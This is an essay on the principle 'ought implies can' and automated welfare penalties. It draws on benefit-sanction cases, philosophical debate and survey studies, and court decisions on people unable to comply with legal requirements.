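# "Ought implies can" and automated enforcement: what AI systems should do when people cannot comply with a rule

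## Automated penalties and people who cannot comply

"Ought implies can" is the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. Philosophers usually credit it to Immanuel Kant. Benefit agencies follow some version of it whenever they accept illness or an emergency as an excuse. The principle has new practical importance because governments and companies now enforce rules with software that cuts benefits, closes accounts, freezes payments and issues fines, and some of the people affected had no way to comply. Any such loss for breaking a rule is a penalty, and it is automated if software imposes it or if it takes effect unless someone intervenes.

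### The claimant in hospital

Suppose a woman lives on unemployment benefit, which she will lose if she misses an appointment on Tuesday morning. On Monday night an ambulance takes her to hospital without her phone, and she stays there for two weeks.

Suppose a job seeker under Australia's penalty system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, misses a Tuesday appointment listed in her Job Plan, the tasks she has agreed to complete. Her provider, the contractor that supervises her job search, records the absence, and she gets a message on her phone. Under the Department of Social Services' *Suspensions, demerits & reconnection*, a guide for decision makers, she has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If she does neither by the following Tuesday, she receives a demerit and her payment stops. The demerit is provisional until someone has spoken to her about the absence, but the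 suspension takes effect without that conversation. She can restart her payment, with back pay, by contacting the provider. If four weeks go by without contact, the rules provide for cancellation, though the government paused cancellations under that provision in September 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

Two of the worked examples in the guide involve car accidents, and both end well. Ben crashes on the way to a compulsory activity, gets a text message, contacts his provider and has his demerit removed. Sonia misses an activity for no good reason, crashes the next day, and phones to explain why she cannot attend the rescheduled one. Almost the only difference between them and the woman on the ward is that they could reach a phone.

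Real cases resemble hers. In 2008 Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, could not attend an appointment to renew her Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. She called the Indiana office to say she was in hospital, NPR reported, but still lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate". She also lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her benefits back, according to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*. In Britain, a man lost benefit for missing a job centre appointment three days after he went to hospital with severe epileptic seizures, according to the BBC's *Benefit sanctions scheme 'pointlessly cruel', say MPs*. He had given officials evidence of the hospital stay, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative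 Justice Council.

### What counts as being unable

"Ought implies can" entails that if a person cannot do something, they are not obliged to do it. The woman on the ward could not attend on Tuesday, so she had no duty to attend. Concluding that she should not be penalised takes one more premise, that nobody should be penalised unless they broke a duty they actually had. Philosophers dispute whether inability removes the duty or only the blame, but on either account somebody owes her a further reason for stopping her money.

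She had two duties, to attend and to give notice if she could not, and she was unable to do either. Other people can do one but not the other, such as someone with a stomach bug who cannot travel but can phone. Services Australia's *Assessing reasonable excuse for non-compliance with mutual obligation requirements*, the instructions for staff who investigate missed requirements, says that the financial penalty still applies if a person had a reasonable excuse for the absence but could reasonably have called beforehand and did not. An inability therefore excuses a person only from the particular duty they could not meet, at the time they had to meet it.

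Sometimes the obstacle lies wholly outside the person, as when the trains stop running or snow closes the road and nobody could have made the journey. This is physical impossibility, and it is usually easy to check. In the hospital example the obstacle is incapacity, meaning that the person's own body or mind prevents them from complying. Incapacity also covers people who cannot understand what the agency requires because of a cognitive impairment, and they may look well.

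Lack of means is different again: a healthy person may have no phone, no fare or no fixed address. It often arrives together with incapacity. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes an Irish teacher who broke her ankle in 2019 and could not travel to the welfare office to register for an identity card, without which the department refused her benefits. (She also objected to the card on privacy grounds, so "could not" and "would not" were mixed even here.)

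People with a conflicting duty could have attended, but only by failing someone else. British guidance for officials, *Failure to attend good reason*, covers lifeboat crews and part-time firefighters on duty, and people who have temporarily had to take over the full-time care of a child. An agency can also cause the conflict by booking two compulsory activities for the same hour. When that happens, Services Australia tells its staff not to count the absence as a failure.

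People may also fail to comply because, through no fault of their own, they do not know what is required. A letter may go astray, or the recipient may be unable to understand it. In Britain, *The Social Security (Work-focused Interviews) Regulations 2000* require officials to take account of misunderstandings caused by learning, language or literacy difficulties, or by misleading information from an official.

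A separate group of people have complied, or have an excuse, but cannot prove it in the form the system accepts. Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026) reports on a woman who visited her local benefits office daily with thousands of pages of documents. The state let the coverage she was fighting for lapse for months and told her she had not complied. People can also have trouble proving their identity. According to Human Rights Watch, British auditors found in 2019 that only 38 per cent of applicants for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, managed to verify their identity through the government's online service, though most of the rest were presumably who they said they were.

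Inability that people bring on themselves is the hardest kind to classify. Services Australia accepts drug or alcohol dependency as an excuse the first time, given evidence, but not from someone who has used it before and then refused treatment. Its staff guidance also directs investigators to consider whether the reason was foreseeable or within the person's control. *What's good reason*, from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), summarises a case in which a British judge took a narrower view. Officials argued that a claimant with epilepsy should have arranged a home assessment in advance. Judge Church held that the regulation concerned the claimant's health at the relevant time, so the question was what a reasonable person would do on the day. If the woman on the ward had ignored her doctor's advice for months, that might count against her under the Australian guidance, which considers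 control, but not under Judge Church's test, which considers only the day itself.

Most of these excuses do not require strict impossibility. Services Australia treats a journey of up to 90 minutes as reasonable for a person with full-time requirements and up to 60 minutes for a person with part-time ones. It therefore does not expect anyone to take a two-hour bus ride, even if they could, but it does expect a person with full-time requirements to take an 80-minute ride with three changes, which may be miserable. Comcare's *Reasonable excuse*, guidance from Australia's federal workers' compensation authority, excuses injured employees from activities that could make their condition worse, including ones they could physically manage, but does not excuse mere unwillingness. These officials apply a standard of reasonableness, whereas "ought implies can", read strictly, protects only people for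 whom compliance was impossible. Excusing people who could have complied only with great difficulty requires a separate argument about how much a rule may fairly demand.

### Where the example goes wrong

According to Australia's Department of Social Services, a person should face a financial penalty only after repeated failures and several assessments to make sure the behaviour is deliberate. But when someone is absent and then silent for five days, the record looks the same whether they were defiant or unconscious in hospital. A rule of this sort is over-inclusive because its wording covers cases that its purpose does not. Automation can make over-inclusive rules more attractive. Britain's Universal Credit adjusts payments to the wages a claimant receives within a calendar month, however often the employer pays, so two pay packets in one month can make a person look richer than they are.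 Human Rights Watch reports that the British government chose this method deliberately, in part because it was easier to automate.

An over-inclusive rule does no harm if the people it should not have covered are excused. In the hospital example, the excuse can fail at three points.

A rule may make no exception for people who cannot comply. *Unable to disclose change of circs, recoverable overpayment?*, a thread on a British forum for benefits advisers, concerns a disabled man who kept receiving benefits in hospital after his entitlement to them had ended. He said he had been physically incapable of reporting the change or asking anyone else to. The department replied that it did not matter whether he could reasonably have reported it. No tribunal had yet ruled on the department's argument for recovering the overpayment, but if it is right, evidence that he could not report the change would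 not help him. Social Security Scotland's *Pension Age Disability Payment decision making guide* is more lenient, and names hospitalisation as a circumstance in which a person cannot reasonably be expected to report a change within the usual month.

In other cases, the rule allows an excuse, but the facts never reach the system that applies it. New America notes that Omega Young's message to a call centre did not get into the electronic record. Australian software checks a person's record before it accepts a report of non-compliance. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it compares the date of the event with other entries, such as an exemption or income, and a later entry can reverse the penalty. The check cannot find a hospital admission until someone enters it. Officials can also overlook an excuse they have already accepted.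 In the New Zealand Social Security Appeal Authority's *2016 NZSSAA 053* (2016), a man explained that he had missed an appointment because the letter never came, and the ministry agreed not to cut his benefit. When he missed another appointment two months later, officials overlooked that agreement, treated the new absence as his second failure and told him his benefit would stop.

At the remaining point, the agency would accept the person's excuse, but only if they come forward, and they cannot. In *What to do if you’ve been sanctioned while on ESA*, Citizens Advice warns people on a British sickness benefit that they could lose money despite having a good reason if they don't give it within five working days of the notice. Whatever kept the woman on the ward from her appointment also keeps her from giving her reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman raised this worry about automatic suspensions,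 which can affect people who struggle to respond in time or who never received the notice.

If the law has no excuse for people who cannot comply, it needs to change. Lost facts about a person's situation call for better records or a link to the hospital's. Neither change helps much if people without phones still have to call to avoid a penalty.

### What software changes

Officials penalised people who could not comply long before they had computers, and the British man with epilepsy lost his money even though officials had his evidence. Software makes it possible to issue penalties on a much larger scale. Australian providers issued 1,373,295 payment suspensions to 734,220 job seekers in 2023–24, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. If just one in a hundred of those suspensions fell on someone who could not comply, that would make more than 13,000 wrongful penalties in a year. The Antipoverty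 Centre, a campaign group, cites official data showing that suspension notices rose from 504,000 to 618,000 between the second and third quarters of 2025. A single software error can also affect many people at once. In January 2021 the French family benefits agency updated its program for calculating housing allowance. Human Rights Watch reports that, by the agency's own estimate, 1 to 2 per cent of about six million recipients, or at least 60,000 people, had delays or errors.

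Automation also changes the pace of enforcement. Once somebody has logged an absence, each later step can take effect on its scheduled date without anyone deciding to take it, and the whole sequence can finish during an ordinary hospital stay.

The person may also never meet an official. When Mary Holmes went to her local office in Missouri to apply for food assistance, she learned that staff there no longer held interviews in person and that she would have to wait for a call centre to ring her, as Howe recounts in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. A clerk at a counter can notice a plaster cast, or that the applicant has not understood the question. An official who sees only the file can still look for evidence of a good reason. In *ADM chapter K2*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tells decision makers to search a claimant's history and notes for such evidence and not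 to rely on the referral alone. The royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

Automation here covers three different technologies. Fixed-rule software applies conditions that a programmer wrote in advance, so the same entries always give the same result. It typically fails because a rule is wrong or missing. According to research by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, described in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Colorado's benefits system had more than 900 incorrect rules in the mid-2000s, and pregnant women lost out on Medicaid as a result.

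A statistical fraud score uses data to estimate how likely a person is to cheat. SyRI, a Dutch program, used employment, benefit, debt, education and housing records to flag people to agencies, which then had up to two years to open an investigation. A court ruled against it in February 2020 because people could not see how it calculated the risk and so could not challenge their scores. Such scores influence whom officials investigate, but they do not take into account whether the person was able to comply.

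Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can reply to or judge a message written in ordinary words, such as "I was in hospital and my phone was at home." Fixed-rule software may have no field for such an explanation. However, a language model can also accept the same explanation from someone who was at home all along.

The Nation (2026) reports that American officials are handing more decisions about public services to various kinds of automated systems. But the penalties and payment errors in Australia, France, Colorado and Universal Credit came from fixed-rule software. They are good evidence of what happens when a rule doesn't allow for the facts of a case, but they are little help in predicting how well a language model would judge an excuse.

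There are roughly four views on how automated penalty systems should treat people who cannot comply. Some people want software to apply one rule to everybody, because an exception for hospital patients will also excuse people who invent a hospital stay. Others want the rule to list in advance who is exempt, such as hospital patients, and want software to find those people from existing records where it can. A third group wants an AI model to read each person's explanation and judge whether it excuses the breach. A fourth wants no penalty to take effect until a human official with the legal authority to withhold it has considered the case.

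## Whether inability removes the duty or only the blame

Kant wrote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* that "duty commands nothing but what we can do." He argued in the same book that if the moral law commands people to be better now, they must be capable of being better. Scholars still debate how far he accepted the principle now named after him. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) traces the idea back to Cicero.

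Logicians write the principle as Op → ◇p. Here p is an action, such as attending an appointment, O means "it is obligatory that", ◇ means "it is possible that", and → means "if … then". So if attending is obligatory, it is possible. Equivalently, if attending is impossible, it is not obligatory (¬◇p → ¬Op, where ¬ means "not").

Standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for reasoning about duties, has no symbol for possibility, so anyone who wants the principle that ought implies can has to add it. In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson found a way to derive it instead. He defined p as obligatory if, necessarily, failing to do p brings a sanction, and he added the axiom that it is possible to avoid the sanction. If p were both obligatory and impossible, failure would be certain and the sanction unavoidable, which contradicts the axiom. The derivation is valid, but it assumes that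 people can avoid sanctions, and the woman in hospital could not avoid hers.

Most philosophers also attach a time to the principle. *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Cohen, 2017) defends a version in which, if a person ought at a given moment to do something, then at that moment she can do it. The woman's duty to attend would therefore have ended by the time the ambulance took her away. Cohen means a duty that depends on the facts, not on who knows them, so it makes no difference that the agency had not heard about the ambulance.

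If an agency books a claimant into two compulsory activities at the same hour, "ought implies can" does not by itself show that she lacked either duty, because she could attend either activity. She also needs the rule that anyone with two duties has a duty to do both. Since she could not do both, she cannot have had both duties. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject either this rule or "ought implies can".

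### Duty, blame and penalty

People who appeal to "ought implies can" may be making any of three claims. The strongest, the duty claim, is that inability cancels the duty, so the woman broke no duty by staying on the ward. The weaker blame claim is that she had the duty and failed in it, but nobody may blame her for that. The weakest, the penalty claim, is only that it is unfair to penalise her for something she had no chance to avoid, whether or not she had a duty or is to blame.

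Ordinary apologies fit rather well with the claim that inability removes only the blame. Someone who misses a friend's wedding because of a burst appendix may say "I should have been there", and mean it, without admitting any fault.

Figueroa Rubio (2024), in *Interpreting Action with Norms*, examines legal cases in which a person cannot do what the law requires yet still seems to have an obligation to do it. Such cases arise easily in law because legislators can, in principle, demand anything. He separates rules of conduct, which set out what people must do, from rules of imputation, which determine when others may hold a person responsible for a breach. He argues that ability affects both what an authority can sensibly prescribe and whom it can hold responsible. A lawyer using this distinction can say that the attendance rule still applied to the woman on Tuesday but that she is not responsible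 for breaking it.

### Arguments that inability cancels the duty

A common argument that inability removes the duty starts from the purpose of "ought". People tell each other what they ought to do in order to influence their behaviour, and no instruction could have got the woman from the ward to her appointment. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) suggest in *Does ought imply can?* that ordinary people think of a duty as a constraint on behaviour, and that it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to stay in force when it could have no effect.

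This is a good reason not to tell her on Tuesday morning to go, but a weaker reason to think she has no duty. Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, argues that people have responsibilities that exceed their abilities, although encouraging them to do what they cannot is pointless. A general rule can also guide most of the people it covers even if it is useless to one of them on a particular morning.

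Peter Vranas offered a more exact argument in 2007. An obligation to do something, he argued, gives a person a reason to do it. She can have a reason to do something only if it is a potential action of hers, which requires both the ability and the opportunity to do it. So she can be obliged to do only what she has the ability and opportunity to do. The woman on the ward lacked the ability to travel, and a healthy claimant whose trains have stopped lacks the opportunity. On Vranas's account, neither has a duty to attend.

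The premise about reasons is the doubtful one. A father on a cliff who sees his daughter drowning far below seems to have an overwhelming reason to save her, and that reason explains why he searches for a rope. A defender of Vranas will reply that he has a reason to look for a way to save her, since he can do that, but no reason to save her unless a way exists. Both descriptions fit his behaviour, so someone who already doubts the duty claim can doubt the premise too.

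Other philosophers argue that nobody is to blame for failing to do what they could not do, and that people ought to do only what they would be to blame for not doing, so nobody ought to do what they cannot. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, suspect that this reasoning explains much of the principle's popularity. But people can fail to do what they ought without being to blame, even when they could have done it. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle, she ought not to have given it and could have withheld it, but she is not to blame.

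### Arguments that the duty survives

In 1984, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong challenged the claim that inability removes a duty, using the example of a man who breaks a promise on purpose. Adams promises to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a cinema so far away that he can no longer meet Brown on time. If inability removes duties, Adams has released himself from his promise by going to see a film, which seems absurd.

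Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally. A listener infers a conversational implication because the remark would otherwise be pointless or misleading, but the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. For example, "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add "in fact, they all have". Likewise, telling a claimant that she ought to attend usually suggests that she can. But "you ought to repay me, though I know you can't" is not a contradiction, unlike "he is a married bachelor".

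A defender of the duty claim has a good answer to the cinema case. Adams had a duty to keep himself free, and he broke it at five o'clock, when he could have done otherwise. He is to blame for that and owes Brown an apology, even if at half past five he no longer has a duty to be somewhere he cannot reach. The same is true of a job seeker who flies to Spain on the morning of her appointment. Debt is harder for the defender to explain, because an insolvent borrower still owes the money. The defender has to say that owing a debt is different from having a duty to pay it today.

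In 2011 Peter Graham objected to "ought implies can" by considering when it is right to use force against people who cannot help what they are doing. Suppose a surgeon with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill one patient for organs that would save five others. A bystander may surely stop him, even though more people will then die. Graham argues that the best explanation of such judgements is that the surgeon would be acting wrongly, and therefore has a duty he cannot fulfil. But the patient's claim to protection might justify the force by itself, whether or not the surgeon could have stopped.

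### What people say when researchers ask them

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' intuitions, and since 2015 several philosophers have surveyed other people on the question. Buckwalter and Turri ran eight experiments with American participants recruited online. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport but cannot, because of either a car accident or clinical depression, depending on the version. They then chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80 per cent chose "obligated but not able", as did 88 per cent of those who read about the depression.

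The results were similar for a man who sees a girl drowning but whose legs have been paralysed since birth: 95 per cent said that he ought to save her but was unable to. In the last experiment, which returned to the car accident, 85 per cent of one group said that Walter was obligated but unable. The researchers asked a second group about blame instead, and 97 per cent said that he was unable and not blameworthy. If we take these answers at face value, most participants think that inability removes the blame but not the duty.

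Kurthy and colleagues suspected that the participants were only summarising the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then has an accident. They repeated the accident version and got a similar result, with 88 per cent choosing "obligated but not able". When they reworded the options for another group, only 5 per cent chose "obligated, even if not able" and 88 per cent chose "not obligated, because not able". In a further study, they asked 31 people who had picked the original wording whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation once he could not fulfil it, and 23 said no.

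In their next study Walter was in hospital, much like the woman in the benefits example, and 126 of 127 people said he was not obligated to collect Brown. The word "because" in the answer might have influenced them, so the researchers removed it in a story about a playground safety worker whose sudden paralysis stopped him clearing up broken glass. This made little difference, with 84 per cent saying he had no obligation, compared with 88 per cent with the original wording. The majorities were smaller when lives were at stake. For a lifeguard who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers, 79 per cent said she was not obligated to rescue both.

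Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues tested a case similar to the cinema one in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral “ought” judgments for impossible actions* (2016). Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides that he does not want lunch and stays at home until 11.45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11.45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68 per cent denied it. When he had stayed at home on purpose, 60 per cent agreed, though he was just as unable to get there. In the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledged that many people think such an "ought" unfair, but he thought morality worked that way.

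The team's second experiment, with 195 people, used only the breakdown scenario. Among those who accepted that Adams could not keep his promise, ratings of "ought" rose with ratings of blame (a correlation of 0.24) but barely correlated with ratings of ability (0.07). The correlation with blame is modest, and the near-zero correlation with ability did not recur in the third experiment. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's data in the same way and found that "ought" correlated with ability at 0.32 and with blame at 0.40.

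Later studies cast doubt on the stay-at-home result too. Cohen reports that when the philosopher Michael Hannon repeated the study, 70 per cent of participants agreed that Adams ought to meet Brown. Hannon then offered more precise statements, and 58 per cent of those who had agreed chose a statement that Adams should have left earlier. So at most three in ten of all participants thought Adams was obliged to do the impossible.

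Thompson (2019) had people think aloud as they answered the Chituc team's questions, and interviewed them afterwards. Their ratings resembled the original ones. But Schwitzgebel (2022), who supervised the research, reports in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* that almost 90 per cent of them spoke consistently with "ought implies can". Some meant that the man ought to try to get there, others that he should have set off in time. Turri objected, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, that people use "ought" to describe duties, to urge others to fulfil them and to cast blame, and that the interviewees may have shifted between these uses. They may have, but people filling in a questionnaire can also do so without researchers hearing it.

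Turri also pointed out that inability seems to remove legal duties but not moral ones. This would matter for benefit rules, which are legal, but the evidence is thin. In his experiment with Buckwalter, 74 per cent of participants said a paralysed bystander had no legal obligation to save a drowning girl. But 61 per cent said the same of a bystander who could swim to her, so most people probably thought the law does not require rescue.

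The largest of these studies reveals little about whether a duty survives inability. In *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi (2018) asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when someone on crutches boards. The typical respondent agreed that the passenger ought to give up the seat, even if the passenger was asleep. But the typical respondent to a separate question also agreed that the sleeping passenger *could* give it up, presumably because sleepers wake.

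In cases like the hospital one, where the inability is nobody's fault, the better-designed experiments suggest that most people accept the duty claim. The results are less clear for people who make themselves unable on purpose. Whether the claim is true is a separate question. Henne and colleagues argue that if the meaning of "ought" included "can", as the meaning of "bachelor" includes "male", competent speakers would not say that people ought to do what they cannot do. Vranas had written in 2007 that a conceptual truth need not be obvious, and if he is right, most respondents could be wrong about it.

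### What an enforcer has to accept

An agency deciding whether to stop the woman's money does not need to settle this. If her inability cancelled the duty, she did nothing for which it could penalise her. If she broke the duty blamelessly, she does not deserve a penalty. Even if the duty survived and somebody insists on blaming her, there is still a reason not to penalise her. Imposing a penalty is normally fair largely because people could have complied and kept their money, and on Tuesday the woman could not comply. Anderson's axiom, that it must be possible to avoid the sanction, is therefore a good rule for designing penalties, even though it is a questionable assumption about duties.

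People seem to consider whether someone could have acted otherwise, even without any theory of "ought". Buckwalter and Turri cite experiments in which one player divides resources and others punish a greedy division significantly less when the divider had no generous option.

The penalty claim also gives a sensible answer about the job seeker in Spain. She could not attend on Tuesday either, but she could have avoided the penalty by taking a later flight.

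Enforcers still have to recognise inability, and one result suggests that they will sometimes fail to. Everyone who read about Walter's car accident agreed that he was literally unable to reach the airport. Only 32 per cent of those who read about his depression agreed, although they were told that he was psychologically unable to go. They also blamed him more, with an average rating of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with just under 2 among those who read about the accident.

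Whether inability removes the duty or only the blame affects what the agency should write in the woman's file. If she had no duty, the file should show no failure, which is how Services Australia treats absences caused by double booking. If she had a duty and an excuse, the file might show both the failure and the excuse, and officials can overlook the excuse, as they did in the New Zealand case.

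A defender of strict liability, which is liability for a breach without proof of intent or fault, could accept that the woman had no duty to attend and did nothing blameworthy, and still reject the penalty claim. The defender might say that the benefit is a payment for people who attend, so withholding it punishes nobody. This reasoning is more persuasive about a factory owner, who chose a risky business and can insure against its losses, than about someone who needs the payment to live on. Or the defender might admit that the loss is unfair to her but think it worth imposing, because checking who could have complied is expensive and an exception for her would also help people who lie. "Ought implies can" does not answer that argument, which is about the burden that sparing her would place on everyone else.

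## How courts treat people who could not obey

The legal version of "ought implies can" is the maxim *lex non cogit ad impossibilia* ("the law does not compel the impossible"). Figueroa Rubio opens his article with the king in *The Little Prince*, who says that if he ordered a general to turn into a sea bird and the general did not obey, the fault would be the king's. Judges often follow the maxim but sometimes refuse to. Either way, they have to settle questions that philosophers can leave open, and so does anyone who writes enforcement software. These include who must prove that obedience was impossible, and whether it matters if people got themselves into the situation.

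In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways to fail at making law, including demanding the impossible, keeping rules secret and applying them retroactively. He thought that a government that failed completely in any of the eight would have no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. He also argued that when a rule demands the impossible, officials must either commit a serious injustice by enforcing it or ignore violations, which weakens respect for the rule. Software can ignore a violation only if a programmer has provided for it.

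H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that punishment is fair to a person only if they had the normal capacity to do what the law required and a fair opportunity to use it. Vranas used much the same two conditions, ability and opportunity, to decide whether a person has a duty at all.

Many laws forbid things that nobody considers immoral, such as competing with a state transport monopoly. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart argued that it is still unfair to punish people who break those laws without choosing to. He therefore rejected the popular idea that excuses matter because they show that the person is not wicked. The same reasoning applies to people who miss an appointment at a benefits office without choosing to.

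Hart also explained why courts accept fewer excuses than fairness might suggest. Lack of muscular control is fairly simple to prove. It is harder to prove that someone did not know a gun was loaded, and harder still to prove that passion or partial mental illness overcame them. The harder cases depend more on the person's own account, so judges are more cautious about what Hart calls "defects of the will". Buckwalter and Turri's participants were similarly more willing to accept Walter's car accident as an inability than his depression.

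### When obedience was physically impossible

On 11 October 1926, Jetha sailed from South Africa to India. Two days later a court provisionally took control of his estate because he was insolvent, and on 11 November his creditors held their first meeting, which the law required him to attend. When he came back, a Durban magistrate convicted him of failing to attend. The magistrate accepted that Jetha could not physically have been there, but reasoned that he must have known when he sailed that bankruptcy proceedings were likely, so his absence was his own fault.

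In *Jetha v Rex* (1929) the appeal court found no ground for the conviction. Jetha could not have known the date of the meeting until it was over, and he could not have got there even if he had known. The magistrate and the appeal judges agreed about what was possible on 11 November but disagreed about whether Jetha's conduct in October should count against him. The appeal judges thought it should not, because he did not yet know what he would have to attend. A job seeker who flies to Spain on the morning of an appointment she knows about could not use this argument.

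The same judge, Dove-Wilson, had refused the defence in a slightly earlier case, *Rex v Korsten*, where the accused had failed to comply because he did not know the law. The judge held that the accused had an absolute duty to find out. South African courts generally ask whether anyone in the accused's position could have complied. The accused must point to some evidence of impossibility, but the prosecution must still prove guilt.

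An English court was much stricter four years after Jetha's appeal. Germaine Larsonneur, a Frenchwoman, landed at Folkestone on 14 March 1933 with permission to stay provided she did not work. On 22 March the Home Office changed the condition and required her to leave that day. She went to the Irish Free State, which deported her. According to the case summary *Rex v Larsonneur*, Irish police took her in custody to Holyhead, in Wales. She was charged with being in the United Kingdom without permission, and a jury convicted her. On appeal Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, upheld the conviction and called the circumstances of her return "perfectly immaterial". The prosecution had to show only that she was a foreigner in the country without permission.

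The government was pleased with the result. According to Hansard (1933), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP asked the Home Secretary about the case and about an organised trade in marriages of convenience that gave foreign women British nationality. The minister replied that officials had been working against such marriages for years and that the case suggested they were succeeding. The legal scholar David Lanham argued in 1976 that Larsonneur had largely brought the trouble on herself by going to Ireland to arrange such a marriage. If so, a court could have convicted her for that reason, but Lord Hewart's reasoning would apply equally to a woman whom kidnappers had put ashore.

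English judges kept the rule for decades. In *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Soblen* (1962), Lord Parker said that breaking the later version of the same immigration order was an absolute offence, meaning that guilt did not depend on the person's state of mind.

Criminal lawyers often say that every crime requires a voluntary act, but this requirement may not protect people like Larsonneur. In *Time Frames, Voluntary Acts and Strict Liability*, Husak and McLaughlin discuss the philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that applying it to strict liability is arbitrary. Whether Larsonneur acted voluntarily depends on where the story starts, because she did not choose to enter Holyhead but did choose to go to Ireland. If an offence requires fault, a court can look for the moment when the person was at fault, but under strict liability it has no such moment to look for.

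### Being homeless and sleeping outside

American courts have asked whether the Constitution forbids punishing people for what they cannot help. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. The justices said that ninety days in prison was not cruel in itself, but that even one day would be cruel and unusual punishment for a status, meaning a condition rather than an act.

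Six years later a man named Powell argued that he could not help being drunk in public because he was an alcoholic. He lost five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority said Texas had punished him for an act, going out while drunk, and that it did not matter if the act was in some sense involuntary. Justice White, who cast the fifth vote, was more sympathetic to Powell's theory but thought Powell had not proved that he was unable to stay off the streets that night.

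The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this disagreement in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass, Oregon, has about 38,000 residents, and an estimated 600 of them are homeless on any given day. The city banned camping on public property. It punished a first violation with a fine, repeated violations with an order to stay out of a park, and breaking that order with up to 30 days in jail. A federal appeals court had barred western cities from enforcing such bans when their homeless people outnumbered the "practically available" shelter beds. The trial judge therefore treated everyone without shelter in Grants Pass as involuntarily homeless. He did not count the beds at the town's charity shelter, partly because residents there had to give up smoking and attend religious services.

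The Supreme Court sided with the city by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the ban punished conduct, not status, because it applied equally to a homeless person, a backpacker and a protesting student. Justice Gorsuch added that the constitutional text contains no guidance for judges on when homelessness is involuntary or when a bed is available. The dissenting justices replied that sleep is a biological necessity. *Eighth Amendment Rights of Homeless Individuals*, a note in a journal of psychiatry and law, recounts their argument that, on the majority's reasoning, California could have saved its addiction law by punishing people for "being an addict and breathing".

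The dissenters seem right that the line between status and conduct is a poor guide to who could have obeyed. A person with nowhere to go cannot stop sleeping, just as an addict cannot stop being addicted. But the majority's worry about administration was also reasonable. Software could quickly compare the number of people with the number of beds, but that test would excuse both a man who had turned down a free bed that night and a woman who had looked for one and failed.

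McJunkin (2025) distinguishes punishing a status from punishing involuntary conduct and from punishing conduct for which the person is not culpable. After *Grants Pass*, the ban on cruel and unusual punishments covers only punishment for a status. Even that may offer no protection against most automated penalties, because the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had never applied the ban to civil fines. The Court suggested other protections, including Oregon's defence of necessity, which is for people who break the law to avoid a greater harm and may cover campers with nowhere else to go. The size of the fines could also matter. The trial judge had separately found them excessive, and the city did not challenge that finding on appeal, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson*.

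### People who cannot pay

The same court has been much more protective of people who are too poor to pay a fine. In 1980 a Georgia judge put a man named Bearden on probation for burglary and receiving stolen property, and ordered him to pay a $500 fine and $250 in compensation. Bearden borrowed the first $200 from his parents and then lost his job. He could not read, and he looked for other work but found none. Shortly before the remaining $550 was due, he told the probation office that his payment would be late. The judge revoked his probation and sent him to prison.

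The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). The state could have imprisoned Bearden if he had been able to pay and refused, or if he had not seriously tried to find work or borrow the money. But if he had made all reasonable efforts, it was "fundamentally unfair" to revoke his probation automatically, without considering another punishment, such as more time to pay or community service. A court may still imprison someone who has tried hard to pay if no alternative would punish or deter adequately.

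The opinion is less clear about who must prove what. A judge needs evidence and findings that the person was somehow responsible for not paying, but the justices also referred to a probationer who has "demonstrated" real efforts. They cited with approval an appeals court that had refused to protect defendants who deliberately or negligently squandered their money. They also noted that lack of fault may not protect people who are dangerous, such as a drunk driver who cannot control his drinking. In 2019 Colorado's highest court applied the rule to other probation conditions that people break because they lack money, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Sharrow v People* (2019).

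The purpose of civil contempt is to make someone obey a court order. A judge may jail a parent who refuses to pay child support, and the parent can end his confinement by paying. If he has no money, jail cannot make him pay. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court said that there is no reason to continue a civil contempt case when compliance is impossible, but that the person must produce evidence that he is presently unable to comply.

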